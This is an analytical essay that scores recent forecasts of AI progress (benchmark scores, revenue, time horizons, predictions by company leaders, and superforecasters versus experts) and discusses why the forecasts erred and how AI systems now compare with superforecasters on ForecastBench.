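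| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 0.1 to 0.2 |

These forecasts were good compared with those in the earlier contests. Two of the five benchmark medians were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. The starting scores make the SWE-bench forecast look slightly better than it was, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 71.7% while the survey was open. Measured from 71.7%, the multiplier is only 0.6.

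The respondents who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified sensibly expected AI companies to train specifically for the test, and they knew that scores often climb quickly after passing 50%. But a score of 88% would have exceeded the combined results of all the models Epoch AI had tested, which together had solved 87% of the problems at least once.

Respondents underestimated revenue the most. The survey gave them a starting figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the true total was around $6.4 billion. Many of those who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling from the correct starting point would have given about $19 billion, so the old figure accounts for only a small part of the error.

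The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, mostly because of the weapons question.

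People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts for the next twelve months than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### What the expert panel predicted

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed the same people roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public. Because everyone answers the same questions and sees the same background figures, the panel is the best available source for comparing these groups.

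In the first round, the panel predicted the best score on FrontierMath, whose problems can take expert mathematicians hours or days:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Median member of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Outcome | 40.7% | 94% by September 2026 | Already passed |

The 2025 score was within the range the experts thought plausible, since the typical expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41%. The later forecasts were much too low. For 2030, the typical expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 93%, and AI passed that level more than four years early.

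The 94% comes from Todd, whose October 2026 comparison of forecasters draws heavily on the panel. Todd took part in the panel and says he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which would be an error of 62 percentage points. But Murphy and colleagues asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, not 2026, so Todd probably meant 2025. That would cut his error to about nine points and fit his remark that he was more optimistic than most, because the median expert forecast 31% for that year. His main point holds either way, because the whole panel's forecasts for 2030 were far too low.

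Some forecasts were too high. The 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) had a median of 65.7% and gave only a 25% chance of a score below 52%. They overestimated the score by 25 points, more than twice the expert panel's error for the same date.

LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, has a similar history but less reliable numbers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives median expert forecasts of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the benchmark's hardest problems. Todd said 23% for 2026. The institute recorded a score of 33% for GPT-5.2 soon after that forecasting round closed in December 2025, while Todd puts the best end-of-year score at 53%.

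A reader's comment on the institute's article may help explain the gap. The hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 53% would mean eight. The problems also change over time, and the forecast is judged by the highest score, so one lucky run on an easy set would count. AI beat the forecasts on either figure, but the figures differ by only three problems, too few to say precisely by how much.

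*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts for time horizons. At that point, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success was an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had predicted about six hours and still considered that on track in October.

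The panel's forecast of AI use at work is harder to score. According to Todd, most forecasters expected people to use AI in 4% of working hours by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had shown the panel a figure of 2% for late 2024, which a revised version of the research later raised to about 4.1%. The forecasters again underestimated how much people would use AI, but they overestimated the growth, expecting use to double when it rose by about 40% on the revised figures.

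The experts' forecasts of working hours were also much more spread out for later years. When Murphy and colleagues combined every expert's range into one distribution, its standard deviation grew from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030. Across all such questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

One question resembles Sequoia's 2030 column. In the panel's "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels of Pulitzer quality by 2030 and no freelance software engineer can outperform it. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave this a 23% chance, superforecasters 14% and the public 26%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025) objects that respondents predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match, rather than giving the scenario's probability.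 A person who felt certain that a quarter of the panel would pick "rapid" would have answered 25%, whatever they thought of AI's prospects. The objection is fair, so the 23% is only a rough guide to what experts believe about the 2030 milestones.

### Were superforecasters the slowest?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that experts were less wrong, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The evidence for ranking superforecasters below experts is strong for 2022, when superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament gave the AI outcomes less than half the probability that experts did.

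It is much weaker for 2026. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters also expect human-level AI slightly earlier than experts do, in 2047 rather than 2050. When the panel rated AI's eventual importance a second time on a ten-level scale, superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 and experts by 0.20, which left the groups almost level. Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds on this question as the evidence changed, as people with good forecasting records are supposed to do.

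Superforecasters remain more cautious than experts about machines in the physical world. In 2025, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. It will be several years before we know which was closer. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster explains that AI improves faster than people adopt it.

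Expertise made less difference than one might expect. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists.

Todd judges company leaders on different evidence, because nobody gave them a fixed list of questions. He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18. That is a pace multiplier between 0.33 and 1. Amodei's forecast about code fits this range if it refers to code merged at Anthropic, where the multiplier was 0.4 at best. AI 2027, which Lifland and Kokotajlo graded at 65% and later 75%, also fits, though it isn't a company leader's forecast.

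The strongest evidence for the leaders' forecasts is in mathematics. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, within "a year or year and a half". People later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, published a solution 20 months after he spoke, two months past his longer estimate. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said AI was "very far away" from anything serious on them. The panel's median expert gave a 10% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027.

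But statements like this are easy to find once the event has happened. Elon Musk also runs an AI company, and his prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was more than slightly too optimistic. The leaders' most important forecasts, which put human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, are mostly unresolved. Until somebody scores a complete list of their forecasts, the safest version of Todd's claim is that company leaders were closer than the panel about the abilities they were working on directly.

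### The loudest predictions

AI Forecast Ledger gives the opposite impression, with one hit and four misses among its settled forecasts. In each miss, the forecaster expected too much too soon. The misses are Musk's prediction, Amodei's forecast about 90% of code, Sam Altman's expectation that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

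The ledger and Todd can both be right. Suppose a hundred people give dates for some milestone, spread evenly from 2026 to 2035, and AI reaches it in 2028. The median forecast, which a panel would report, was two or three years too late. But the people who said 2026 probably got the most press coverage, so a list of famous predictions will show one that was too optimistic.

How the forecasts were graded adds to the difference. The ledger marks a forecast as right or wrong at its deadline, so something that arrives a few months late counts the same as something that never arrives, while Todd measured how far off the forecasts were.

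Hinton's case shows how much a forecast's grade can depend on the test. He said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The ledger graded this on employment and found that the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That refutes his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't settle whether AI could read scans better than they could by 2021, because hospitals might employ more radiologists for many other reasons.

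The only forecast in the ledger that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky had backed it in a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano. Of the four AI outcomes in the Persuasion Tournament, both groups had given this one the lowest probability.

Such collections can also contain predictions that underestimate AI. In 2023 Taylor predicted that by 2025 AI might solve a certain word puzzle, which required a 20-word sequence with exact rules about repetition, but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. Taylor later marked this prediction as false because it had underestimated reasoning models.

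### Why the forecasts went wrong

Todd blames his early misses partly on giving weight to an older trend. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often predicted progress halfway between the old rate and the new one.

The panel's median forecast has the time horizon rising from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. That is about 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months, which is almost exactly the trend METR reported in March 2025. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast. So the median expert predicted the rest of 2026 as if the faster growth since 2024 had not happened or was about to end.

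The old trend can't explain the longer forecasts, which were even slower. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach eight hours in September 2027. The median expert said 2030, so must have expected progress to slow well below that rate.

Another of Todd's explanations is that he misread percentages, which understate the importance of small early gains. The FrontierMath forecasts partly support this. The best score was 19% in April 2025, and the median expert expected 31% by December. If the score had kept rising at that expected rate in log-odds, it would have reached 74% at the end of 2027 and 98% at the end of 2030. The median expert forecast 55% and 75% for those dates, while Todd's forecast of 97% for 2030 almost matches the log-odds trend. But that trend reaches only 53% at the end of 2026, and AI had already scored 94% by September, so forecasters who used log-odds would still have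 missed an acceleration.

The choice of questions may also have been biased. Question writers prefer benchmarks where scores are likely to change, since a benchmark stuck at zero for five years makes a dull question. AI companies then train their models for the popular benchmarks. A forecaster who treated such a benchmark as a random sample of hard tasks would predict scores that were too low.

This probably contributes, but it can't be the main cause. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its problems in 2000 for their importance and difficulty, long before anyone could have known which ones AI would solve. Company revenue isn't a benchmark. In the AI 2025 survey, some respondents who allowed for companies training to the test still overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified.

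The explanation with the least support is that forecasters confused capability with adoption. If they had judged AI's abilities by how little they saw others use it, they would have underestimated benchmark scores but predicted adoption well. Some of their reasoning does resemble this. Many of the low forecasters on FrontierMath doubted that companies would keep investing in mathematics, and many AI 2025 respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because they would look dangerous. But revenue, which depends on adoption, exceeded the AI 2025 forecasts by more than any benchmark did. A year later, superforecasters on the panel also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion annualized by the end of 2026. The companies had passed $100 billion by July.

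Adoption forecasts were more accurate when they concerned the whole economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. The public's worries about technology grew far less than the AI 2025 respondents expected. Forecasters clearly underestimated purchases of AI services, but not the later stages of adoption, which are using those services for a large share of working hours and changing the economy.

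### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are the newest competitors in forecasting. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on questions drawn from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and from prediction platforms.

Superforecasters had expected to keep their lead over AI for some time. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published by Good Judgment, a company that organizes superforecasters, quotes one who thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". When it was published, superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than AI on questions from prediction platforms. By July 2026, one AI system ranked above the median superforecaster on those questions, and several were indistinguishable from superforecasters in overall accuracy, according to Forecasting Research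 Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

The comparison is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. ForecastBench also covers conflicts, economic data and current events rather than the future of AI. An AI system that predicts next month's share prices as well as a superforecaster could still repeat the panel's mistake of extending an old trend when asked about AI in 2030.
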